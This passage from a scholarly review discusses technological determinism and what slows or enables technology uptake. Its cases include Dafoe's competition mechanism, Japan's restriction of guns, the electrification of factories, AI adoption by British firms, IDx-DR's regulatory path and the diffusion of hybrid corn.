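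Winner's other main complaint was that constructivists explain where a technology comes from but say little about its effects on people and avoid judging whether it was good. The complaint about effects was fair to the early studies. In 1996 Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch responded with a study of the car in rural America, where some people at first called it the "devil wagon". The car changed farm life, and farmers later found their own use for it as an engine, jacking up a wheel to drive a washing machine or a corn sheller. But the study doesn't say whether the car was good for rural communities, and Winner wanted scholars to take a position on such questions.

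### Social shaping and actor-network theory

MacKenzie and Wajcman's social shaping approach overlaps with Pinch and Bijker's work but starts from larger influences on design, including costs, the state, class and gender. Joyce and colleagues quote a description of it as "a perspective rather than a theory". A typical case is the historian David Noble's study of automatic machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, while another, numerical control, used instructions that programmers wrote in an office. Noble argued that numerical control won largely because the Air Force paid for it and managers wanted to move control off the shop floor. A researcher who looked only at arguments among the tools' makers and users might have missed both reasons.

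Actor-network theory departs from Pinch and Bijker, who explain a machine by the groups around it. The French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, with John Law in Britain, replied that these groups take shape in the same process as the machine, so they cannot explain it. They study networks in which people, organisations and objects all affect the result. Callon's example was a plan by the French electricity company EDF in the 1970s for an electric car. EDF expected Renault to build the bodies, consumers to give up petrol cars and cheap catalysts to work in the fuel cells. The catalysts became contaminated, and Renault's engineers fought the plan. Callon describes both as parts of the network failing to do what EDF had planned for them. This tells the story well, but it removes the distinction between a technical shortfall and a social constraint. Anyone forecasting uptake needs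 that distinction, because better chemistry might have fixed the catalysts but would not have won over Renault.

### Determinism among its critics

Joyce and colleagues describe three ways researchers who reject determinism fall back into it. Some divide history into periods named after technologies, such as "platform capitalism". Others attribute too much to one technical feature, adding "algorithmic" to ordinary parts of a job such as supervision and pay. Many also study the same few workplaces, mostly taxi and delivery apps, although most workers deal with small changes to older equipment.

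Joyce and colleagues' best example comes from New York taxis before the ride-hailing apps. The city made drivers install satellite tracking, which gave officials data on every trip and weakened the drivers and their unions in pay negotiations. Compulsory card payments then sent fares through taxi firms and other intermediaries, which could make deductions that drivers could not check. Many researchers attribute very similar complaints to the app companies' algorithms, but no algorithm was involved here. Joyce and colleagues conclude that these technologies strengthened an existing imbalance of power rather than creating it. This correction is persuasive, but it still implies that the technology had an effect, since the drivers were worse off once they had the equipment.

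Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, makes a different criticism. Since few scholars defend strong determinism, he thinks sociologists should pay more attention to how the belief works among citizens. The belief partly fulfils itself, because when people ask only for help adapting to a technology, nobody steers it, and it then seems to arrive by itself. His example is the term "agribusiness", which politicians and companies in mid-century America used to present highly centralised farming as inevitable while government policy was helping to bring it about.

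Dotson also argues briefly against the idea that people will build whatever they can. If this were true, every possible invention, or at least every profitable one, would exist, yet promising technologies have failed. The argument works against that strong claim, but not against a more careful determinist's claim that some technologies are very hard to refuse.

### Dafoe's defence

Dafoe, now a director at Google DeepMind, began his doctorate at Cornell, in a leading department for the sociology of technology. He wanted to explain long-run trends, and recalls his teachers telling him that the question was itself determinist and that no serious scholar was a determinist. He replied to this attitude in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), arguing that the word "determinism" is now used mainly by critics and covers a range of claims, some weak enough for sociologists to accept.

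He discussed several of these claims in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. One is that people can pursue political goals through design, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is technological momentum, the tendency of a large system to become hard to change once people have built around it. For example, a city that has spread out for the car is hard to adapt for pedestrians. A third is that technologies have unintended consequences. The boldest is that some long-term trends, such as the growth in the energy that societies use, persist whatever particular people want.

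Dafoe's most useful contribution is to argue that whether determinism applies depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Researchers who study a few engineers over a few years tend to find choice and accident, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to find regular patterns. He compares them to scientists studying water. One shows that wind makes ripples, another shows that stones make waves, and a third notices that the sea is high when the Moon is overhead. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the third because nobody can see the Moon pulling on the water. Likewise, a sociologist who sits in on design meetings will not see technology acting as a force, but there may still be a long-run pattern to explain.

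The comparison with tides helps but does not settle the matter, because physicists have a theory of gravity that explains how the Moon causes tides and predicts their size. Without an equivalent for technology, the long-run trends might be the sum of many choices, or a result of how historians select what to measure. Dafoe accepts that the missing mechanism is a real challenge. He calls the link between a study's scale and its conclusions a robust finding, but scholars also choose methods that suit their views, so the method may not be what produces the conclusion.

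The mechanism he proposes is military-economic adaptationism. Lynn White, the author of the stirrup argument, once wrote that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". The argument goes in steps:

1. A new technology appears, and different societies make different choices about it. At this stage they are free to ignore it.
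2. One society uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger.
3. Societies need land, money and people to keep their way of life going, and they compete for these.
4. The society with the advantage gains at the expense of the others, by trade, by threats or by war.
5. The others then adopt the technology, or lose resources until they can no longer choose for themselves.

The last step usually isn't needed, because leaders see it coming. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers discard a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. A finance minister who reads that a neighbour has built railways can imagine the next war and start building. A close study of that decision might find only ideas and ambitions, even though competition shaped it through the minister's fears.

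The theory applies only where there are rivals, the technology gives a large advantage over them, and the rivals can use it too. Dishwashers fail the second condition because they don't help a country take or hold territory. Most consumer goods, and nearly all choices between versions of a technology, fall outside the theory.

### Japan's guns and nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gun-making under central control and, in his account, paid gunsmiths not to make guns. This policy protected a social order with the samurai at the top and lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He promised to return with more ships. Fifteen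 years of upheaval followed, and in 1868 a new government took power and set out to learn Western industry and weapons as fast as it could.

The order of events fits the theory well. Japan's refusal lasted as long as no stronger power challenged it, and ended soon after one did. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the sea had probably given Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. But Dafoe's account is too simple. Guns did not vanish from Tokugawa Japan, and villagers kept many of them to drive animals off their crops. He also chose the case because it is unusually clear, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

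Dafoe's British example is weaker. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, and he says that costs and the crisis of war pushed it to adopt a national grid around the Second World War. However, Parliament had already set up the body that built the grid in 1926. The pressures of the First World War may still have contributed, but a twenty-year difference matters if the claim is that war forced the change.

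Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the theory. Few technologies give a state a clearer advantage, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine did. South Africa had built a few and then dismantled them, and many other countries, such as Germany and Japan, could have built them long ago but did not.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, point to studies of the Cold War that help explain why nuclear weapons did not spread more widely. The United States and the Soviet Union held so much of the world's power that they could cooperate to limit the spread, as two dominant firms might divide a market. Treaties and alliances also reduced what other countries stood to gain from the weapons. The case shows that competition among states need not spread a powerful technology to everyone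 who could use it. But because the strongest competitors kept their own weapons, it doesn't show that a society can safely give up an important technology while its rivals keep it.

A defender of the theory could answer that sixty years is not long, since Japan restricted guns for over two hundred. That is true, but if a refusal that ends confirms the theory and one that continues just hasn't ended yet, no case can count against it. The theory is testable only if it predicts when or where adoption should be faster.

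### Competition and adoption since 1820

Milner and Solstad make a prediction of that kind in explaining why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. In their account, owners of older businesses usually press governments to block new technology, and governments often give in. Giving in is more dangerous when power is spread evenly among countries, because challenges from abroad are then more likely. Adoption should therefore speed up when power is less concentrated.

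They measured the use per head of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in more than 150 countries from 1820 to 2008. They stopped counting a technology when its use began to decline in the leading country, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after the telephone did not look backward. For the concentration of power they used a standard index:

C = √[ (Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) ]

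Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's power resources, averaged over population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. If four states have a quarter each, C is 0. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.52, and C is √(0.27/0.75), or 0.6. The actual index has ranged between 0.22 and 0.42.

Milner and Solstad found that adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. When the index of concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in use per head rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, which shortens the doubling time from about sixteen years to about twelve. Wars, civil wars and changes of political regime had smaller effects. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the relationship became about 20% stronger,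 as the theory predicts.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the study. The main analysis has over 80,000 observations, but the index has only one value for each year, so the supposed cause is measured fewer than two hundred times, and neighbouring years resemble each other. When Milner and Solstad averaged everything by year and added the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect fell by about a third but remained statistically significant. The rise of new industrial powers such as Germany and the United States may also have spread power and technology at the same time.

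They tried to establish the direction of cause in two ways. First, they found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They say this shows an order in time and does not prove a cause. Second, they recalculated the index without iron, steel and energy, which partly measure technology, and got similar results.

Their account of Swedish railways shows what the cause might look like in a particular case. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for over a quarter of a century, and private schemes had failed. Opponents warned that railways would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853, parliament approved large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Speakers had known for years that trains could move troops, so the danger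 was new, not the technology. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

Milner and Solstad chose Sweden as one case to illustrate their argument, and *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing. The Swedish case is still useful evidence because it supports both Dafoe and his opponents. Fear of other countries pushed Sweden to adopt a useful technology, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts. But the railways of 1854 were much the same as those parliament had been refusing, and when Sweden built them depended on landowners, ministers and a distant war.

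### What each side must concede

Sociologists have to accept that studies of single designs cannot rule out pressures that work over a century and across many countries. They also have to accept that physical performance is one cause of a technology's success, and that some refusals are temporary because of what rivals can do with the technology. For example, advice that a government is free to decline a new weapon is bad if it ignores the country's neighbours.

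Determinists have to accept that the mechanism explains little about the form a technology takes and can't predict when it will arrive. It is compatible with a delay of two centuries, while a business forecast usually covers five or ten years. Competition is also a social arrangement. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which should weaken the pressure he describes. Arguments about national security still influence governments, though.

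The mechanism may apply more directly to firms, which can go bankrupt in a way that countries rarely do. If one haulage company refuses a cheaper lorry, its rivals can undercut it until it gives in or closes. But if the law forbids all hospitals to let a machine prescribe drugs, a hospital that obeys loses nothing to its rivals, and competition does not push any of them to adopt the machine. A forecaster who expects competition to bring a technology into use therefore needs to know whether the obstacle affects one firm or the whole industry, and whether competitors abroad face it too.

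## How do social constraints slow, redirect or stop a technology?

Social constraints most often delay a technology or change what people do with it. Lasting refusal is rarer, and in the best-documented cases it depends on a law that binds every competitor at once or on the intended users being unable to see the technology's benefit.

### Uncertainty and trial

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers listed five attributes that shape people's guesses about how well something new will work for them. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than the old one. Compatibility is how well it fits people's habits, values and past experience. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is how easily people can test it on a small scale, as Iowa farmers did by planting a little hybrid corn beside their usual seed. Observability is how easily other people can see the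 results. Adoption is faster when complexity is low and the other four are high. Because adoption depends on how people perceive these attributes, the same product can do well in one town and badly in the next.

Rogers opened his book with a failed health campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of about 200 families. A health worker named Nelida spent two years trying to persuade housewives to boil their drinking water, which carried typhoid and other diseases, and she won over eleven of them.

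Boiling water was simple, and a family could try it for a week using some firewood. One obstacle was that it conflicted with local beliefs. Villagers classed food and drink as "hot" or "cold" and associated boiled water with illness, so they saw a healthy person who drank it as acting like an invalid. Families also couldn't see the results. A child protected from typhoid looks the same as a child who would never have caught it, so a week's trial couldn't show whether boiling the water had helped.

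In Los Molinas this uncertainty prevented uptake in most homes, at least for those two years. Where a small trial gives a clear result, uncertainty usually only delays uptake, because the first people to run the trial provide evidence for everyone else.

Rogers wrote that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the differences in how fast innovations spread. These figures are probably too high, because researchers mostly asked people for their opinions of an innovation after they had decided whether to adopt it. People who have just bought something are likely to say that it suits them.

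Rogers was franker about another weakness of his field, which he called its pro-innovation bias. This is the assumption that everybody should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering it. He thought the bias arose mainly because organisations that promote an innovation often pay for the research on it, and because a successful innovation leaves behind users to interview, while a rejected one leaves very little to study. He had shown the bias himself. For his doctorate, in 1954, he interviewed an Iowa farmer who refused to use chemical sprays because he said they killed earthworms and songbirds, and Rogers classed him as a laggard. He later wrote that by newer standards the farmer was an innovator, an early convert to organic farming.

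The term "social constraint" can mislead because it suggests an obstacle to something good. The villagers of Los Molinas were wrong about the water, but the Iowa farmer had a reasonable objection, and a count of non-adopters would include both without distinguishing between them.

### Reorganisation

A firm sure of a technology's benefits may still have to reorganize to get them. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on productivity. He pointed out that the electric motor had also taken decades to produce its full gains.

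*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories used to distribute power. A steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The overhead shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the whole factory. A large plant might have thousands of feet of shafting, with thousands of oilers that workers had to fill every day.

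American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For years most of them simply put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This was useful when the power came from a distant dam, but it left the factory floor unchanged. Later, engineers divided machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor.

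Unit drive made the shafts unnecessary, and most of the gains came from this. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey factories because the walls no longer had to support heavy machinery overhead. Manufacturers could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant without doubling back, and alter one department without shutting down the others.

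Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth, measured as output relative to capital and labour together, had been below 1% a year for about three decades before rising above 5% in the 1920s. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

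David and Wright think factories were slow to switch to electric power mainly because the old ones still worked. Suppose a paid-off steam mill costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric mill would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year to repay the loan to build it. The owner saves money by keeping the steam mill until it wears out. A newcomer, who would have to borrow to build either kind of mill, does better with the electric one. So an industry can take decades to change over even if everyone in it agrees that the new method is better.

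The delay had other causes, and some were technical or price problems rather than social ones. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for large plants. Politics also played a part, because electricity became much cheaper only after utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise the money for large regional networks. Then the end of mass immigration from Europe made labour 50 to 70% more expensive relative to other prices than it had been a decade earlier, which gave firms more reason to reorganise work. David and Wright stress that several changes came together in the 1920s, so the need for new buildings does not explain the whole forty-year delay.

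The need to reorganise therefore delayed the full use of electricity more than its adoption. A simple count of adopters would include a mill with one big motor in the basement, even though the mill had hardly begun to benefit.

### Management and AI in British firms

Economists have recently looked for a similar dependence in AI. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether better-managed firms were more likely to adopt it. They used a British government survey of firms with at least ten employees, excluding farming, finance and the public sector. They had usable answers about technology from 7,525 firms that took part in both 2020 and 2023. Of these, 8.6% used AI in 2023, and half said that it did not apply to their business.

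The main analysis covers 1,292 firms. Some used AI, and the rest said it would apply to them but they had neither tested nor used it. Coyle and colleagues gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1, based on its 2020 answers to 16 questions about how it dealt with problems, what performance indicators it tracked, how it set targets, and how it trained and promoted staff.

Among firms of similar size, age, industry and region, a firm with a score of 1 was 24 to 27 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with a score of 0, but few firms scored near either end. The standard deviation of the score, which measures how far firms typically are from the average, was 0.16. A difference of that size goes with about four percentage points more adoption, in a sample where roughly a third of firms used AI. The association is modest, and the whole statistical model accounts for little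 more than 2% of the variation between firms.

Performance indicators and targets had the clearest links with AI use. The links with problem-solving and employment practices were weaker and could have been due to chance. Among firms with several sites, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were about six percentage points less likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI.

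This association does not show that better management causes firms to adopt AI. Nobody assigned management practices to firms at random, and something else, such as strong competition, might lead a firm both to track its performance and to try AI. Coyle and colleagues give two arguments for a causal reading. They measured management three years before adoption, so adoption cannot have produced the scores. The scores also did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, as they should have if well-run firms were simply better at everything. They accept that these arguments are not conclusive. Three-quarters of the firms already used cloud computing and 70% used specialised software, so the scores may have predicted AI adoption only because AI was new. They also suggest that firms which already monitor their staff closely may want AI to do more of it.

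In an appendix, they compared firms that used AI with firms that had tested it but were not using it. The management score did not predict which group a firm was in. If the association is causal, management seems to affect whether firms try AI more than whether they keep using it.

On this evidence, weak management probably delays the adoption of AI, much as old factory buildings delayed the adoption of the electric motor, but the size of the effect is unknown. The survey covered 2023, so it cannot test Aschenbrenner's argument that more capable systems will need less reorganisation. It also recorded only whether a firm used AI, not how much.

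### Professional roles

Technology can also disturb the relations between occupations. For *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), the sociologist Stephen Barley observed the radiology departments of two American hospitals, which he called Urban and Suburban, as each began to use its first CT scanner. The scanners were identical, and most of the staff were new to CT, which combines many X-ray measurements into images of slices through the body.

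Before the scanners arrived, authority in both departments was clear. Technologists took the X-rays, and radiologists, who were doctors, told them what to take and interpreted the results. The doctors' authority rested largely on knowing more, including about the technologists' own work. A CT scanner could upset this, because the person at the controls might understand the machine better than the doctor.

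At Suburban some of the technologists arrived with CT experience that most of the radiologists lacked. Radiologists had to ask subordinates what an image showed, which embarrassed both sides. Over time the radiologists spent less time in the scanner room, and the technologists made most of the routine decisions. At Urban the technologists were beginners. Radiologists gave them detailed orders, reversed their own instructions without explaining why, and sometimes took over the controls. The technologists learned to wait for orders, which made them look less competent and gave the radiologists more reason to direct them. Urban's technologists eventually gained some independence too, but its radiologists kept much more control than Suburban's.

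Both departments used their scanners, so professional roles did not prevent uptake here, but they affected who decided what to scan and how. This is a problem for the simple version of the effects claim, because the same machine led to two different social arrangements. The machine still had an effect, since it unsettled the old relations in both departments.

*Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010) describes Barley's study as the seminal one in research that found the same technology had very different consequences in similar organisations. Barley's two departments are a small sample, though, and the difference between them may come mostly from one staffing decision, whether to give the new machine to experienced technologists or to beginners. If so, a forecaster could have known about that decision in advance, which is encouraging for anyone trying to predict how people will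 use a technology.

### Rewards and everyday use

Lotus Notes was an early program for sharing work across an organisation. Staff could use it to send e-mail and to build databases and discussion forums that colleagues elsewhere could read. Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, studied its introduction at a large consulting firm that she called Alpha. She conducted 91 interviews between February and June 1991, beginning before one of the firm's offices installed the program, and also observed meetings and training classes.

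Alpha's chief information officer had tried Notes for a few days, decided that it was a breakthrough and bought it for the whole firm so that consultants could pool their expertise. He used no pilots because he thought, in line with the uptake claim, that people would "drift into new ways of doing things" if a tool was compelling enough.

Consultants took up the e-mail in Notes enthusiastically but did not share their expertise. One reason Orlikowski gives is that they did not understand what Notes was for. Many had heard about the purchase from the newspapers, and one asked whether it was a new version of the spreadsheet program they already used. Training consisted of a video and workbook or up to four hours of classes, and presented Notes much like any other personal software.

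The other reason was how the firm rewarded people. Alpha judged its consultants by the hours they could bill to clients, and reading or writing in a shared database was not billable. It also had an "up or out" system, in which consultants competed for a few promotions and those who missed out were expected to leave. Special knowledge made a consultant stand out, and one said, "If I shared that with you you'd get the credit not me." Others worried about liability, because Alpha had no rules about who could see the databases or who was responsible for their contents. A consultant might find that a colleague in another city had relied on an outdated memo with his name on it.

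The consultants had both poor training and poor incentives, so it is hard to tell from them alone which mattered more. Two other groups at Alpha offer a partial comparison. The firm's technical staff, who had no billable hours or up-or-out promotions, did use Notes to exchange expertise, but they also understood the program better. The principals, who had reached the top of the firm and had tenure, were less afraid of sharing than the consultants below them, and Orlikowski found that every level except theirs used the program mainly as a personal tool. Everyone was offered the same training, but the chief information officer had concentrated on winning over the principals first, so they may also have had a better idea of what Notes was for. Both comparisons fit the view that incentives mattered, but neither separates the effect of incentives from that of understanding.

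Her evidence covers only the first months in one office, and she warned that habits might change with experience. In that period, Alpha's reward system and limited training changed how employees used the program but did not prevent its use. The firm had a licence for everyone, and the program became a popular e-mail system. A survey of adoption would have shown a success, although hardly anyone outside the technical staff used the program for the purpose Alpha had bought it for.

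### Rules, liability and payment

Medicine has obstacles that a single clinic cannot remove, whereas the organisations in the cases so far could have removed theirs. One technology that faces such obstacles is IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the program decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the photographs.

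The first obstacle was regulatory approval. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the program on 900 patients in ten American primary care clinics. It correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 91% of those without it. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, allowed the company to sell the program. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

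The second was liability. A patient can sue a doctor who misreads a photograph, but here no doctor had read it, and a family practice was unlikely to want to answer for an eye diagnosis that none of its staff could make. The company therefore accepted responsibility for the program's errors and carried malpractice insurance.

Payment took longer because American insurers pay according to a list of codes for medical services, and the existing codes for retinal photographs were written for interpretation by a person. A code for automated interpretation came into force in January 2021. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, at first left the price to its regional contractors, then set a national rate for 2022. A clinic that bought the program in 2018 therefore waited more than three years to learn what Medicare would pay.

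Wu and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), counted about 15,000 claims under the new code by the middle of 2023 in a large database of insurance records. The database does not cover every claim, but the count is small given that more than 30 million Americans have diabetes and doctors recommend regular eye examinations for most of them. Even so, the service billed under the code was one of the two most-used medical AI services in the count.

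Rules and payment clearly delayed this program, since its capability changed little between 2018 and 2021 while the conditions for using it changed a great deal. But uptake stayed low after these obstacles were gone. Clinics also had to buy a special camera, train someone to use it and fit the photographs into a short appointment. Two and a half years may also be too short a time to judge uptake. A forecaster who had treated payment as the only barrier would have wrongly expected a surge in 2021.

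A law can also stop a technology for generations. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951. Drivers in other states gradually learned to fill their own tanks, and the pumps plainly worked. Oregon relaxed its rules in stages but allowed self-service statewide only in 2023, when New Jersey's ban was still in force. The competition that Dafoe relies on did not undo the bans, because each ban applied to every petrol station in its state and neither state lost much by differing from its neighbours.

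### Health technologies that people abandon

Most projects face more than one of these obstacles. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and her colleagues tried to capture the combination in *Beyond adoption* (2017), which introduced a framework for judging technology programmes in health and social care. The framework is called NASSS, for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Including abandonment matters because a diffusion curve that counts first purchases does not show how many people stop using the device a month later.

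Greenhalgh and colleagues built the framework by reviewing earlier research, in which they found 28 existing frameworks for introducing technology. At the same time, they followed six programmes, including video appointments with hospital specialists, pendant alarms and remote monitoring of heart failure, for up to three years. They spent more than 400 hours observing, held 165 interviews and read about 200 documents. They used the cases to test and revise the categories from the review, then showed a draft to colleagues working on other programmes.

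Greenhalgh and Abimbola's *The NASSS Framework* sets out questions in seven domains, each of which may be simple, complicated or complex. A simple domain has few parts and is predictable. A complicated one has many parts but is still largely predictable. In a complex one, many parts affect each other in ways nobody can predict. The more complexity there is, the less likely people are to keep using the technology.

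One of the six programmes supplied GPS trackers to people with dementia or similar conditions, so that relatives could find them if they got lost. The table gives a rating in each domain for someone with moderate dementia who lives at home. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not Greenhalgh's own.

| Domain | What it involves for a GPS tracker | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | Dementia gets worse at an uneven pace, and many patients have other illnesses | Complex |
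| The technology | The device needs a charged battery, a signal and someone to read the map | Complicated |
| The value proposition | Families get reassurance, but the council that pays may or may not save money on residential care | Complicated |
| The adopters | The wearer may forget the device or resent it, and a relative has to charge it and respond to alerts | Complex |
| The organisation | Someone has to pay, and someone has to answer an alert at three in the morning | Complicated |
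| The wider context | Staff must weigh the person's safety against privacy and the law on restricting liberty | Complicated |
| Adaptation over time | A route that is safe this year may not be safe next year, so families must keep changing the settings | Complex |

Only one row of the framework is mainly about the device. A manufacturer could double the battery life and improve the map without settling who goes out at three in the morning. But a battery that lasted a month would make life easier for the relative who has to charge it, so better technology reduces some of the complexity in the other rows. The framework lists technical shortfalls and social constraints side by side, though it does not separate them as sharply as a forecaster might like.

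Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that programmes with mainly complicated domains were difficult but possible to carry out, while those that were complex in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". On their account, a combination of complexities can prevent a technology from becoming routine even if no single one would.

That conclusion depends on a small number of programmes, and on ratings by researchers who in some cases already knew the outcome. It is easy to find complexity in a project that has failed. Greenhalgh and colleagues said that the framework also showed promise when they applied it to other programmes in advance. A stronger test would have independent raters score many programmes before they began, then count how many of the complex ones were still running five years later.

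## How have technical, economic and social explanations of uptake been tested?

Researchers have tested technical, economic and social explanations mainly by looking for cases in which one possible cause of uptake changed while the others stayed much the same. The best-known cases are hybrid corn, an antibiotic, video appointments with doctors and the use of AI by scientists. No one kind of explanation was best supported in all four.

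### Why slow uptake is hard to interpret

Suppose that 20% of homes in a town have a dishwasher five years after shops begin selling them. A technical shortfall, a high price or a social constraint such as a restrictive lease could each explain that figure, so researchers can't identify the cause from the figure alone. Families' own explanations can be unreliable, because people whose landlord refused them a dishwasher may decide that they never wanted one.

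A better test requires a change in only one cause. Suppose the town council stops landlords from refusing dishwashers, and over the next two years ownership rises from 20% to 35%. In a similar town nearby, where leases don't change, it rises from 20% to 24%. The extra 11 percentage points are an estimate of how much the leases had held ownership down. The estimate is wrong if something else changed only in the first town, for example if its main shop halved its prices in the same month. The comparison also doesn't explain why 65% of homes in the first town still have no dishwasher.

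Technology and social constraints affect each other, so their effects on uptake are harder to separate over longer periods. A manufacturer has little reason to design a machine for small flats if landlords won't allow it, and a machine that never leaks might change the landlords' minds. The more convincing tests therefore cover a short time, or compare people who could choose the same technology in the same year. Randomised trials, such as those run with software developers, can hold many things constant for one tool and one kind of worker. But governments almost never assign licensing laws or insurance rules at random, so most of the evidence on those comes from events that nobody planned as experiments.

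### Hybrid corn in two Iowa communities

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines of maize. By the usual estimate, it yielded 15 to 20% more than older open-pollinated varieties, whose seed farmers could save from their own harvest. Seed saved from a hybrid crop loses much of this advantage, so farmers who switched had to buy seed every year. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) describes this expense as a barrier during the Depression.

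In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross asked why some farmers took up the seed quickly while others waited ten years or more. They had first published results from the study in 1943. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the state's agricultural research station paid for the work because it wanted farmers to adopt its future inventions more readily. Ryan wrote the survey, and Gross, his research assistant, interviewed about 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction.

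Gross asked the farmers when they had first heard of hybrid seed, when they had first planted it, and who had influenced them. Of the 259 farmers in the main analysis, all but two had planted it by 1941. Most had known about it for years before they tried it. They had most often heard about it from salesmen, but most often said that neighbours had persuaded them to plant it. Farmers usually planted it on a small part of their land at first and took several more years to switch completely.

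One strength of the design is that the two communities were close together, so their farmers had similar soil and weather and could buy much the same seed at much the same price. The seed therefore can't easily explain a ten-year difference in uptake between neighbours, and Ryan and Gross could reasonably look for the cause in the farmers and their contacts.

Early adopters of hybrid seed tended to have more schooling and to travel to the city more often, but they also had larger farms. If the seed adds eight bushels an acre, a farmer with 100 acres of corn gains 800 bushels and one with 20 acres gains only 160, while finding out about it takes both about the same effort. Farm size could therefore explain some of what looked like the effect of education or outlook.

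The evidence about neighbours has a different weakness. The first farmer in Scranton to plant hybrid seed had no neighbour who could recommend it from experience, while the last had dozens, so late adopters would probably have named neighbours more often than early ones even if neighbours had no effect on when farmers adopted it. The farmers were also recalling decisions they had made up to 13 years earlier.

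Interviews in Scranton and Grand Junction also could not show how much profit mattered. The two places were similar, and the gain per acre hardly varied between them, so it could not have explained much there, however important it was elsewhere in the country.

### Hybrid corn across the United States

Zvi Griliches, then a doctoral student in economics at Chicago, compared regions instead of people. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used official estimates of the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and in 132 smaller districts within them. He summarised each place's history with a logistic curve:

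P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the percentage of corn land under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling at which that percentage levels off. The slope, b, measures how fast farmers switched, and a sets the curve's position in time. Griliches took the year in which a place reached 10% as its starting date. With b = 1 and a ceiling of 100%, use goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years. With b = 0.5, the rise from 12% to 88% takes eight years instead of four. Iowa farmers went from 10% to 90% in about four years.

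Griliches called the curve a summary device. Like the Bass model, it describes uptake without explaining it. He explained uptake by the factors that determined the curve's start, slope and ceiling.

The dates when areas began adopting hybrid corn gave the clearest evidence of whether slow uptake reflected a technical shortfall or reluctance. Corn that does well in Iowa may fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different, so breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area. Good ones reached the Midwestern Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s. An Alabama farmer who planted ordinary corn in 1940 was therefore not resisting a better seed, because nobody sold one that suited his land. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) ranked places by the year they reached 10% adoption and by the year hybrids first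 clearly outyielded the old varieties in local tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93.

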